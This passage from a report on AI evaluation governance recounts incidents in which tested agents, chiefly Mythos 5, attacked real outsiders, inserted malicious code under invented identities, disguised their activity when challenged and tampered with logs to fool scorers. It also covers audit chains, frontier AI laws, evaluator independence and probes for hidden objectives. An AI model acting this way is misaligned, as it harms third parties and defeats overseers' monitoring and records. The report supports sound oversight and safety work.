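Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had "arguably reasonably" taken real systems for simulated ones. Researchers later restarted Mythos 5 from several points in its transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made little difference to its behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have inferred what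 the model believed from what the model wrote.

Irregular had argued that the shared-name incident revealed nothing notable about any particular model's behaviour. That may be fair for a model that attacks a website with the right name. Anthropic's experiments make the argument hard to apply to Mythos 5, because an open connection explains how a model reached a real system but doesn't explain why it ignored signs that the system was real.

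METR has agreed to investigate all four cases. It will initially have eight weeks, compared with six days at OpenAI, and will have access to Anthropic employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

### AISI's 122 runs

AISI ran 122 tests with seven models to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that agents try to break into. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2.

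In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented identities to vouch for the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on someone being vigilant.

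The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's security team detected unusual data transfers, and within about an hour it stopped every run and isolated the machines. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August and had published its account by the next day. Before publishing, it worked with GitHub, the site that hosts the project, to remove what the agents left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted.

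No agent tried to break out of the test environment into AISI's other systems. AISI names several causes of the incidents. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against real people. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, although agents with correct instructions sometimes misbehaved too. AISI had also accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker and didn't reconsider quickly enough as they improved.

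AISI responded by restricting network access, introducing live monitoring and checking that each task has a permitted solution. On 1 October it published an update on its security changes and the work that remains, and on 23 October it published an examination of why Mythos 5 attempted the attack.

### Measuring safe conduct

These cases suggest five measures that any organisation could report for its own tests, and the table applies four of them. In the Anthropic column, the notification times cover only the three cases disclosed in July.

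| Measure | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's cases | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Out-of-scope actions per run** | Hard to count, because about 1,200 agents shared messages | 4 cases in 7 runs | 19 actions in 122 runs |
| **Time to detection** | 11 days from 8 July, with warnings since May | About 3 months for the earliest case disclosed in July; about 7 months for the January case | 3 days |
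| **Who detected it** | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Anthropic, by reviewing old runs | AISI's security team |
| **Time from detection to notification** | 1 day for Hugging Face, 2 for the public | 3 days for the organisations it could reach, 6 for the public | At most 7 days for the public |

The other measure is the share of past runs that have a complete record, so that someone can re-examine them. AISI was able to review all 122 runs in the affected evaluation. Anthropic reviewed a very large number of transcripts, but that count doesn't show how many runs left no record. An organisation that deletes its logs will find no old incidents and could appear safer than Anthropic for that reason alone.

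Time to detection can also easily look too short if the count starts late. OpenAI's figure is 11 days counted from the renewed activity of 8 July, but its monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June. The evaluation ended 23 days after that alert, with only a brief pause in early July. AISI took about an hour. Organisations should therefore also report the time from the first alert to the end of the test.

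Who detected the intrusion shows whose safeguards were working, so when the victim finds it first, the tester's monitoring has failed. Anthropic found its own cases, but only because another company's disclosure led it to look.

### Out-of-scope actions per run

AISI's count of 19 out-of-scope actions averages about 0.16 per run, but most came from one sustained attempt by one agent, so the share of runs with at least one such action is easier to interpret. If each run used one model, Mythos 5 acted out of scope in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3 per cent). The other five models had no such runs in a combined 44, which is still compatible with a true rate of almost 7 per cent, using the calculation for clean results in the formal analysis.

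Even the difference between Mythos 5 and Sol is hard to interpret. If the runs were independent, a gap this large would be statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.02). But Mythos 5 left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. In its one offending run, Sol reused a credential that another developer's agent had left in public, according to OpenAI. Sol might have had no offending runs if AISI had tested it alone.

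A full simulation avoids this problem and puts no outsiders at risk. In September, AISI reported that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people will install.

OpenAI's own simulation, by contrast, favoured Astra over the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, over 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. OpenAI describes Astra as better at staying within its authorised scope. Both results could be right, because AISI tested for a particular kind of attack, while OpenAI counted several kinds of misbehaviour across a much broader set of tasks. A customer who knew only one result could easily choose the wrong model for a job that resembled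 the other test.

Models may also take harmful actions at different rates in simulations than on real systems. Anthropic simulated the test in which Mythos 5 had uploaded the malicious package. In the simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30 per cent. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. They could do so less often on the real internet, or they could mistake it for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did.

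### Why the rates cannot be compared across cases

AISI found out-of-scope actions in 8.2 per cent of its runs, while Anthropic's July review found them in about 0.004 per cent. The first rate is nearly 2,000 times the second, but the difference is almost no evidence of which organisation was more careful.

The main problem in comparing these rates is that their denominators differ. AISI counted the runs of one evaluation, all with open internet access. Anthropic counted every run in which it thought a model could have obtained access, though in many of them the model may have had no reason to use it. If only 600 of the 141,006 runs had used the three faulty scenarios, the rate in those scenarios would have been 1 per cent. Irregular's figure of fewer than 1 in 10,000 is a share of its "advanced simulations".

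The numerators also differ, because AISI listed separate actions, including failed ones, whereas Anthropic reported cases in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real system. A failed attempt could therefore appear in AISI's count but not in Anthropic's. To find incidents, AISI's staff combined automated scanning with expert reading of a small set of runs, while Anthropic had to rely on software to search most of its transcripts.

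The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models broke the rules of AISI's cyber tests in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of runs. These are rates of cheating inside a simulation, which may suggest how a model would treat other limits but doesn't necessarily affect anyone outside it.

Differences in models and instructions would complicate comparisons between organisations even if they all counted incidents the same way. An organisation can compare its own rates over time if it keeps the tasks, access and counting rules fixed. To compare two models, it should run both under the same conditions and prevent either from finding anything the other left behind.

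### What safe conduct requires

**Someone should verify isolation before each run** by trying to reach the internet from inside the environment and recording that the attempt failed. A check made when the supplier built the test isn't enough, because settings change and people register new websites. If agents need some access, the tester should list the permitted destinations and confirm that everything else is out of reach. The agent's instructions should state the same limits, but the network has to enforce them.

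This check would not have revealed the flaws that OpenAI's agents discovered. OpenAI concluded that no single control is reliable and that organisations need several independent ones, so that one unknown flaw doesn't expose the whole system. An agent that gets past one barrier should face another that doesn't depend on the same software or credentials.

**Live monitoring.** Irregular is right that aggressive behaviour is a poor warning sign in a test of hacking. A connection to an address outside the permitted list is a better one, because it is suspicious whatever the agent is trying to do. Monitors also shouldn't rely on the agent's explanation. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour.

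The test plan should state which events end a run, such as contact with an unlisted system, use of a real person's credentials or an attempt to alter the logs. On-call staff should be able to stop a run without asking the team that wants the results. The agent also needs a way to stop. In Anthropic's January case, the model broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

**Retained run records.** Testers should record every action and network connection in each run and store the record where agents can't change it. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs so that a scorer would accept their cheating. Testers also have to keep records long enough for incidents to be discovered. Anthropic found its January case about seven months later, so a six-month limit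 might have erased the records of it.

METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and have the worst ones investigated in more depth, ideally by independent researchers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* adds that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. The cases described here are therefore a small and probably unrepresentative sample.

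**A named contact for outsiders.** Hugging Face, the open-source maintainer and the owners of the 15 systems never agreed to take part in a test. They need someone they can ask whether suspicious activity comes from a test, and that person needs the authority to stop it. A laboratory's published address would not help a victim who doesn't know which laboratory to suspect. A shared contact point could forward the question to all the major developers and evaluators, and each would have to check its active runs by a deadline. This would be in addition to any legal duty to report an incident.

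### A client's right to have past runs re-examined

Organisations that hire an outside tester depend on its records. Irregular was quick to tell OpenAI about its case, doing so two days after hearing from Anthropic, but only because Anthropic had searched its own transcripts. A smaller client might not have any transcripts to search. Contracts should therefore give every client the right to have its past runs re-examined when the tester finds a fault in a shared environment, another client reports an incident there, or an outsider makes a credible complaint.

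The contract needs to settle how long the tester keeps records, who may read them and who pays. Transcripts can contain passwords taken from victims and details of another developer's unreleased model. Irregular itself wants the parties to agree in advance on a framework for sharing transcripts. An independent evaluator bound by confidentiality could read the records and give each client only the findings about its own runs.

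The evaluator should also measure how well the search works, for example by hiding copies of known or invented incidents among the records before the search begins. If the search finds 45 of 50 planted cases (90 per cent), the true rate for cases of that kind is likely to lie between 78 and 97 per cent. Planted cases may be easier to find than real ones, so the figure is most useful as a warning when it is low. The report should also state how many runs had missing or unreadable records, since the search can't rule out incidents in those runs.

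Suppose the benefits agency hires a company to test whether planted instructions can make the agency's AI assistant send out claimants' bank details. The company's simulated fraudster uses an invented web address, and six months later another client discovers that the address belongs to a real business. The agency could then require the company to search the agency's old test runs for connections to that address. If the search shows that the assistant sent real claimants' details to the business, the agency would know which claimants to warn. If the company has deleted the network logs, the agency can't rule out that details were sent, and it should tell the claimants this.

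## Audit records and the law: who answers for a test and its findings

A test protects people only if someone acts on its findings. To check whether that happens, an auditor can trace accountability through eight records: a named owner for the threat model, an approved scope, a run record, a finding, a decision with reasons, a fix, a retest, and a remedy for anyone the fault has already harmed. Each record should refer to the one before it, so that the auditor can follow a finding forwards or trace a software change back to the test that prompted it.

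### One finding, from owner to remedy

Suppose that in January a new law cut the time for appealing a benefits decision from 60 days to 30, but the benefits assistant still sometimes gives the old figure in Polish. The agency's records might look like this:

| Link | What the record contains | How the link can break |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner** | The head of appeals answers for the "wrong deadline" entry and can suspend advice on deadlines | She leaves, and nobody inherits the entry |
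| **Scope** | On 2 March she approved 500 questions about appeals in each of the four languages | A manager drops Polish to save money and doesn't record the change |
| **Run record** | The log for 9 March holds each question and answer, the model version and the documents the assistant consulted | The log leaves out the documents, so nobody can trace the error |
| **Finding** | 14 of the 500 Polish answers gave 60 days; a benefits lawyer confirmed the error | The tester files it as a minor translation problem |
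| **Decision** | On 11 March the head of appeals suspended Polish advice on deadlines, because a late appeal can cost a claimant the whole payment | The team accepts the risk without recording who agreed or why |
| **Fix** | On 16 March engineers removed an outdated Polish leaflet from the assistant's sources | They block the tester's exact questions and leave the leaflet |
| **Retest** | On 18 March, 500 new Polish questions produced no wrong deadlines | Testers repeat the old questions |
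| **Remedy** | The agency searched its answers since January, wrote to 63 claimants who had received the old figure, and accepted their late appeals | The agency corrects the assistant and tells nobody |

After a tester writes up a finding, it must pass through four handovers before it leads to a remedy. If each handover succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the failures are independent, about a third of findings will never lead to one.

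In practice, the chain has broken at several of these points. OpenAI's responders traced the alert of 27 June to the right test, but the run was allowed to continue. Anthropic had the run record of its January incident for about seven months before anyone turned it into a finding.

It is harder to decide who is responsible for a finding when an organisation buys its model from a supplier. The agency can remove a leaflet, but it can't retrain a supplier's filter that refuses harmless questions in Somali. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) propose a matrix that assigns responsibilities at every stage of a system's life to its leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and the communities it affects. An outside assessor interviews these people about whether they met their responsibilities, scores the system against a table of good practice,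 and recommends improvements in a standard report.

The researchers call their method assurance rather than auditing, borrowing a distinction from accountancy. An audit checks a company's records, while assurance also examines the processes that produced them. The researchers tried their method on a private firm's document-tagging tool and a government agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about it. The early results are encouraging, but the researchers ran both trials themselves and don't claim to have shown that better processes lead to better outcomes.

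### What hosts and red teams owe each other

Sinha and colleagues set out the duties of each side in a test. The host, the organisation whose system is being tested, should define the scope, the attackers to imitate and the evidence it wants. It should give testers reasonable legal protection, let them publish flaws after a grace period, and settle who will notify other affected organisations. The red team should contribute its experience to the rules of engagement and keep to them. It should report flaws under the agreed policy, and consider asking about progress if the host is responsible for notifying others.

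The red team and the host share responsibility for what happens to a finding. The team has to demonstrate the flaw and argue fairly for how serious it is, and the host has to work with the team on a fix. Permission to publish matters most when this cooperation fails, because a host that ignores a finding knows the public will eventually hear of it.

The list includes no duty to people the flaw has already harmed, so a host could meet every item and still leave the 63 claimants uninformed. It also asks red teams to prioritise the host's goals. If the agency cares only about fraud, a red team that follows this advice won't look for false refusals in Somali.

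### Passing a flaw on to others

Security researchers use coordinated vulnerability disclosure for flaws that affect several organisations. The finder privately tells those who can repair the flaw, gives them time to do so, and then publishes it. Sinha and colleagues describe a case in which researchers found a way to extract a model's training data and told OpenAI, which patched it, but Google later released models with the same weakness. Better coordination might have prevented this, though only if Google had been willing to act on a warning.

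A grace period is meant to allow time for a repair, but many AI flaws have no known repair. Researchers have studied adversarial examples, images altered to fool a classifier, for over a decade and made little progress against them. Developers also can't recall copies of a flawed model whose weights are public. For such flaws, Sinha and colleagues recommend longer timetables, coordination among more parties, and defences that don't rely on the model being secure. They also suggest recording an unfixable weakness as a class and each working attack as a separate flaw. The agency could then close its report on one malicious letter template while leaving open the wider problem of hidden instructions in uploads. It should also tell the model's developer, since other customers whose assistants read uploaded documents probably have the same problem.

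Some specialists want new centres, with their own rules, to coordinate work on AI flaws, while Sinha and colleagues would extend the existing security institutions to do it.

According to Sinha and colleagues, researchers who find flaws without an invitation risk losing access or being sued, because the usage policies of leading model providers often do not protect good-faith security research. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal from January 2026, recommends safe harbours for good-faith research and auditing, provided that researchers and auditors follow established good practice. It also warns against leaving a gap in which a tester causes harm and nobody is liable.

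A company can only promise not to bring its own claims. Anthropic could excuse a researcher for violating its terms of use, but not for breaking into Hugging Face. Someone who wants to test the benefits assistant would therefore need promises from both the agency and the model's developer, and neither promise would cover a tester who exposed a claimant's bank details.

### What the law requires

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable models, to conduct and document adversarial testing and to report serious incidents. The EU's Code of Practice, finalised in July 2025, gives these developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, point out that the Act is binding but doesn't prescribe any particular academic benchmark. Two developers could both provide the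 documented evidence it calls for, but with tests that can't be compared.

The Act has separate duties for high-risk systems, which include systems that assess people's eligibility for public benefits. The EU has postponed these duties. An assistant that only answers questions may fall outside the category, so the agency would need legal advice on whether its product is high-risk.

Three US states have passed laws on the most capable models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois law follows the same template as California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act. California requires developers to publish a report describing their assessment of catastrophic risks, and to report critical incidents within 15 days. California's governor had earlier vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, that would have required outside safety checks.

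Illinois brought back the outside check with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments, and say how far outside evaluators were involved, before or when they release a new or substantially changed model.

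Illinois law requires a large developer to hire an independent third party for an annual audit, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) says that neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement.

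Measured against the eight-link chain, the Illinois law is strongest on records:

- **Owner and scope.** Large developers must publish a safety framework and update it every year. It has to cover catastrophic risks, internal governance, outside evaluation and the risks of using models inside the company, according to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).
- **Run records and findings.** The same summary lists rules on auditors' access and on reporting, keeping and publishing audit results. A handout from the software distributor Carahsoft, which is a weaker source than the statute, gives the deadline for reporting critical incidents as 72 hours, or 24 if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
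- **Decisions.** Employees who raise safety concerns get confidential reporting channels and protection from retaliation, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains. This helps when managers suppress a finding.
- **Remedy.** Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law. People harmed by a model would have to rely on other laws to sue, if Carahsoft is right that the Act creates no private right of action.

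The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, so publicity may be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

Skadden describes the audit as a check of the developer's compliance with the Act and its internal controls for compliance, which is narrower than a check of whether the model is safe. If a developer writes an undemanding framework and follows it, an auditor could honestly report full compliance. Because the law is about catastrophic risk, a developer could also pass every audit while its filter refused harmless questions in Somali six times as often as in English.

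### Promises without legal force

The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, covers some of the same ground. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of oversight: controls that monitor models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three and makes sure problems are fixed. The committee's role is close to the decision and fix links of the chain, and it places them above the product team.

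The accord creates no new legal requirements, and Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and agree with that auditor on what counts as passing. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump described the approach as corporate "self-policing".

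Administration officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the same date. The White House announced these deadlines before any had passed and mentioned no penalty for missing one.

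Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic had begun doing so by mid-October. OpenAI said that month that it was still finalising contracts, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

OpenAI had just dismissed three employees. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Outsiders can't tell which account is right. But evaluators depend on employees to tell them which records to ask for, and fear of dismissal could stop employees from doing so, whatever the contract says about access.

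### Access, payment and the right to publish

Anthropic's arrangements are the most detailed that any developer has made public. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers:

| Tier | What the evaluator receives | Who controls publication | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Access for narrowly defined investigations | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio |
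| 2 | More information | The evaluator, subject to redactions that it can challenge publicly | None |
| 3 | Access similar to an employee's | Much as in tier 2 | METR |

Six METR employees have hardware and office space from Anthropic, and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. This is much better than a confidentiality agreement whose existence is secret, because readers can at least learn which redactions METR disputes.

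The first tier gives much weaker assurance. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. But if a first-tier evaluator publishes nothing, readers can't know whether it found no problems or the company withheld approval.

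*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how strong a conclusion an audit can support. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover one system. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. As of January 2026, the paper described Level 1 as the peak of current practice, and Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. It recommended Level 2, with deeper access and a review of the whole company, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. METR's new access may go beyond the practice of that time in some respects.

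Access does little good if the evaluator has too much to lose by displeasing the company. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic's evaluators must be independent and should not, for example, own its shares or receive funding from it. But Anthropic will pay directly for work by Accenture, the consultancy it named as its first embedded evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Accenture would not meet that standard, even if its work turns out to be excellent.

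Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. This would remove the conflict of interest created when companies pay their inspectors, but the non-profits would have to find donors willing to fund inspections of some of the richest companies in the world. The companies would still choose who inspects them, which experts quoted by Reuters regard as a threat to independence.

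*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends several safeguards against this:

- Auditors disclose their financial ties to the company.
- Standard terms stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.
- People wait for a period before moving between auditing and the industry, in either direction.
- A separate body sets standards for auditors and can withdraw their accreditation.

METR's own proposals include private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about limits on access. An auditor could address all of these points in a one-page published statement. It should say who chose the auditor and who paid, what the auditor asked for and didn't get, and who could change the text.

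### Claims that a test cannot check

All of this assumes that an honest auditor with enough access could verify what developers claim. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that some claims cannot be verified by any test that only observes outputs, including red teaming.

Different claims about a model need different evidence. Behavioural tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability or put limits on a measurable bias, but they can't show that it has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one perfectly during the test leaves the same record as a model that never had one. The likelihood ratio in the formal analysis is then 1, so more testing doesn't help.

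Seth and Sankarapu call an assurance "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check, or if the evidence doesn't support the claim. The claim may still be true. They examined 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, and compared the access that each one's evidence implicitly requires with the access outside evaluators normally have. They call the difference the "audit gap" and conclude that none of the 21 is entirely free of it.

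The argument about hidden objectives is sound, but the claim that the law demands proof of their absence is less well supported. Seth and Sankarapu list a report on catastrophic risk and a deadline for incidents as SB 53's explicit requirements. They add the absence of hidden objectives only when justifying their rating of the law, as their interpretation of what its catastrophic-risk claims involve. A lawyer could reply that California asks developers to disclose an assessment, not to prove anything about a model's inner workings. The ratings also depend on judgement. Article 55 and SB 53 have the same access code, but the gap is rated amber for one and red for the other. Seth and Sankarapu checked only 4 of the 21 entries against the original legal texts, and they acknowledge that reviewers may disagree about borderline cases.

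A compliance report is still not proof of safety. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that each step from a model to a whole system, and then to several agents, adds more sources of variation.

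### When the audit is wrong

An audit can also fail on testable claims. Li and colleagues examined their own work on a common kind of audit, in which testers alter a benchmark's questions and check whether the score changes only when it should. Rewording a question shouldn't change the score, but changing its meaning often should. They ran five safety benchmarks on two small open models and found a series of software faults, several of which had already produced believable results.

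One model scored 99 per cent on a test of stereotypes because it almost always preferred the stereotyped sentence in each pair, which the software had marked as the correct answer. A reader could have mistaken that score for near-perfect fairness. In another case, the software could read only 44 per cent of a model's answers and counted the rest as wrong. A third fault prevented one kind of alteration from reaching the model on two of the benchmarks, so a reader would have wrongly concluded that the model was highly stable.

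Li and colleagues introduced one fault while repairing another. Their new scoring program checked only the model's 50 most likely next words or word fragments. The two possible answers were usually not among them, so the program defaulted to the more common answer, and rewording the questions appeared to have no effect. They noticed the fault only when they inspected the underlying probabilities.

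Some results were also hard to interpret. On a test of social bias, one model's score didn't change when the researchers changed the demographic group in the question. That could mean that the model was fair or that the test wasn't working, and the measure couldn't distinguish the two.

Li and colleagues drew up six checks that an audit result should pass before anyone relies on it. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark passed all six, but none could have, because the researchers had not finished implementing two of the checks. The study covers a single team's software, with 200 questions per benchmark. It shows that these faults can happen and stay hidden, but does not estimate how often they do.

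The same thing could easily happen to the benefits agency. If its script looked for the English word "days", it would find no deadline in any Polish answer and so would report no wrong ones. The test would have an owner, an approved scope, a complete run record and a clean result, and an auditor who checked only that the documents existed would approve it.

Li and colleagues want auditors to publish a log of every fault they found in their own process. Each entry would contain eight items:

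1. An identifier and the type of fault.
2. When and how someone found it.
3. Which results it affected.
4. What a reader would have seen and believed.
5. Whether the fault was there from the start or came in during a repair.
6. The fix, with a test that would catch the fault again.
7. How much the main result changed.
8. Whether anything remains unfixed.

The fourth and seventh items matter most, because without them nobody can tell what the wrong number was or how much it changed. An auditor who has found and corrected a dozen faults has at least been checking for them, while an empty log doesn't prove that the audit was sound.

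### Narrower claims, deeper access and several kinds of evidence

The easiest response to these problems is to claim less. Seth and Sankarapu single out Singapore's AI Verify, a set of tests and a questionnaire for organisations that use AI, because many of its claims are about specific, measurable properties, which an outsider can check by rerunning the tests. They want laws to distinguish these claims from claims that a hidden property is absent, and to require different evidence for each. Most of what the benefits agency needs to know is measurable. For example, it can test whether the assistant gives the right deadline in Polish without knowing anything about the model's inner goals.

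A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Regulators accept safety cases for aircraft and medical devices, and some people think better tests of AI would be enough if developers combined them into one. Seth and Sankarapu agree for measurable properties, but they argue that engineers understand how aircraft fail and that physics limits what an aircraft can do; nobody has a comparable account of how advanced AI models fail.

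For the remaining claims, they propose looking inside the model. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones. Those are good results, but the probes would be hard to use on their own. If 1 response in 1,000 were deceptive, probes checking 100,000 responses would flag about 95 correctly and 999 wrongly, so more than nine in ten flags would be wrong.

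In another experiment, teams of auditors tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Teams with tools for examining the model's internals did much better than a team without access to the data. Because the teams also differed in their access to data, the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the tools, but it supports giving auditors more than chat access to a model.

Seth and Sankarapu suggest a pilot in which a developer makes a specific claim, such as that its model reliably refuses to give detailed instructions for making a bioweapon. The developer would support it with refusal rates and three kinds of internal evidence:

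- a probe that recognises the dangerous requests;
- an experiment showing that refusals drop when researchers interfere with particular parts of the model;
- a comparison showing that the relevant structure appeared during safety training.

An independent verifier would repeat the work in a secure computing environment, using pass marks that neither side could lower, and publish the result whether or not it supported the claim.

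Critics object that the proposal could replace one fragile assurance with another. A probe can give the same result twice without measuring what matters, and a developer could train a model to satisfy it. Seth and Sankarapu concede that three methods that agree, though harder to fool than one, could share a mistake, and the proposal is voluntary partly because the techniques are immature. Probes and some of the smaller experiments are feasible on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but the complete set isn't yet practical in secure environments for the largest models, which are the laws' main concern. If the pilot fails, Seth and Sankarapu want governments to ask for more modest claims rather than accept weak evidence for ambitious ones.

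Another approach is to assume the model may be untrustworthy and restrict what it can do. If the benefits assistant can't send messages or open other claimants' files, some hidden objectives become harmless even if nobody detects them. Seth and Sankarapu regard such controls as complementary, since a control limits risk only while it works. Testers can at least attack a control directly, which they can't do with an objective they don't know about.

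An audit describes a system at one moment, whatever evidence it uses. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors state the conditions each conclusion depends on, and that the conclusion lapse automatically when any of them changes. Under that rule, the agency's clean retest of 18 March would lapse if the supplier updated the model, the agency added a source document, or the legislature changed the appeal period again. The head of appeals would then have to order a new test or switch off the Polish advice on deadlines.

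## Where the principles conflict

An organisation that accepts all four principles can still find that advancing one sets back another. It should identify the kind of conflict before giving anything up. The Nuffield Foundation's *Ethical and Societal Implications of Data and AI* describes three kinds. In a true dilemma, nobody can advance one value without sacrificing the other. A dilemma in practice exists only because of current limits on technology, time or money. In a false dilemma, people have overlooked an option that would serve both values. Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019), in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, likewise separate strict moral trade-offs from tensions that better tools or institutions might resolve.

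Money or better design removes part of most conflicts between principles in red teaming, but someone has to decide which principle takes priority in the rest.

### Transparency against safety: publishing attacks

Outsiders can't repeat a test without its prompts, and developers can't prepare for an attack they don't know about. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) found that 36 per cent of the papers it sampled on the security of language systems were in effect closed-source. Defenders who want to try an attack from one of these papers on their own systems must rebuild it first, which gives criminals time to use it.

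However, criminals can also read published attacks. The best evidence on how often people reuse attacks they have seen comes from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players guarded virtual bank accounts with instructions to a language model and tried to talk their way into each other's accounts. Players could read the full text of every attack on their own account. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, analysed the game's 563,349 attack records and found that within a week, players had reused 10.0 per cent of the attacks that had beaten them, compared with 0.03 per cent of similar attacks that were circulating at the time but never reached them.

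The same log helped players repair their defences. After 27 per cent of break-ins, the account's owner returned to the game within a week. In 78 per cent of those cases the owner changed the defence that week, and in 45 per cent the owner used the attack or a close variant on somebody else. Attacks of the same type succeeded against the owner 52 per cent of the time before a change and 22 per cent afterwards. Their success against other players hardly changed, so a repair protects only one account, while a copied attack still threatens all of them.

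The 10 per cent figure is not a reliable estimate for real fraud, because the game used 2023 models, the money was virtual, and the rules encouraged attacks. Reuse came mainly from players who were already attacking others, but this is weak evidence that publication doesn't lead new people to attack, because only 77 of the 3,244 attackers had received an attack before making their first.

Evidence from software security on the effects of disclosure is mixed. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) cites a study of 18 software flaws in which attacks increased by up to 100,000 times after disclosure. But attackers had already been exploiting those flaws for an average of 312 days, so secrecy hadn't protected the victims either.

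Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied a recent surge in disclosures of software flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding such flaws. Mosk found that those firms more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese and Russian firms without access, while the number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change. The share exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, but a share falls whenever the total grows and the number exploited stays the same. This is therefore evidence that the extra disclosures did not bring extra attacks, but not that they prevented any. The firms also fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, which AI developers often can't do.

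### Transparency against safety: publishing test items

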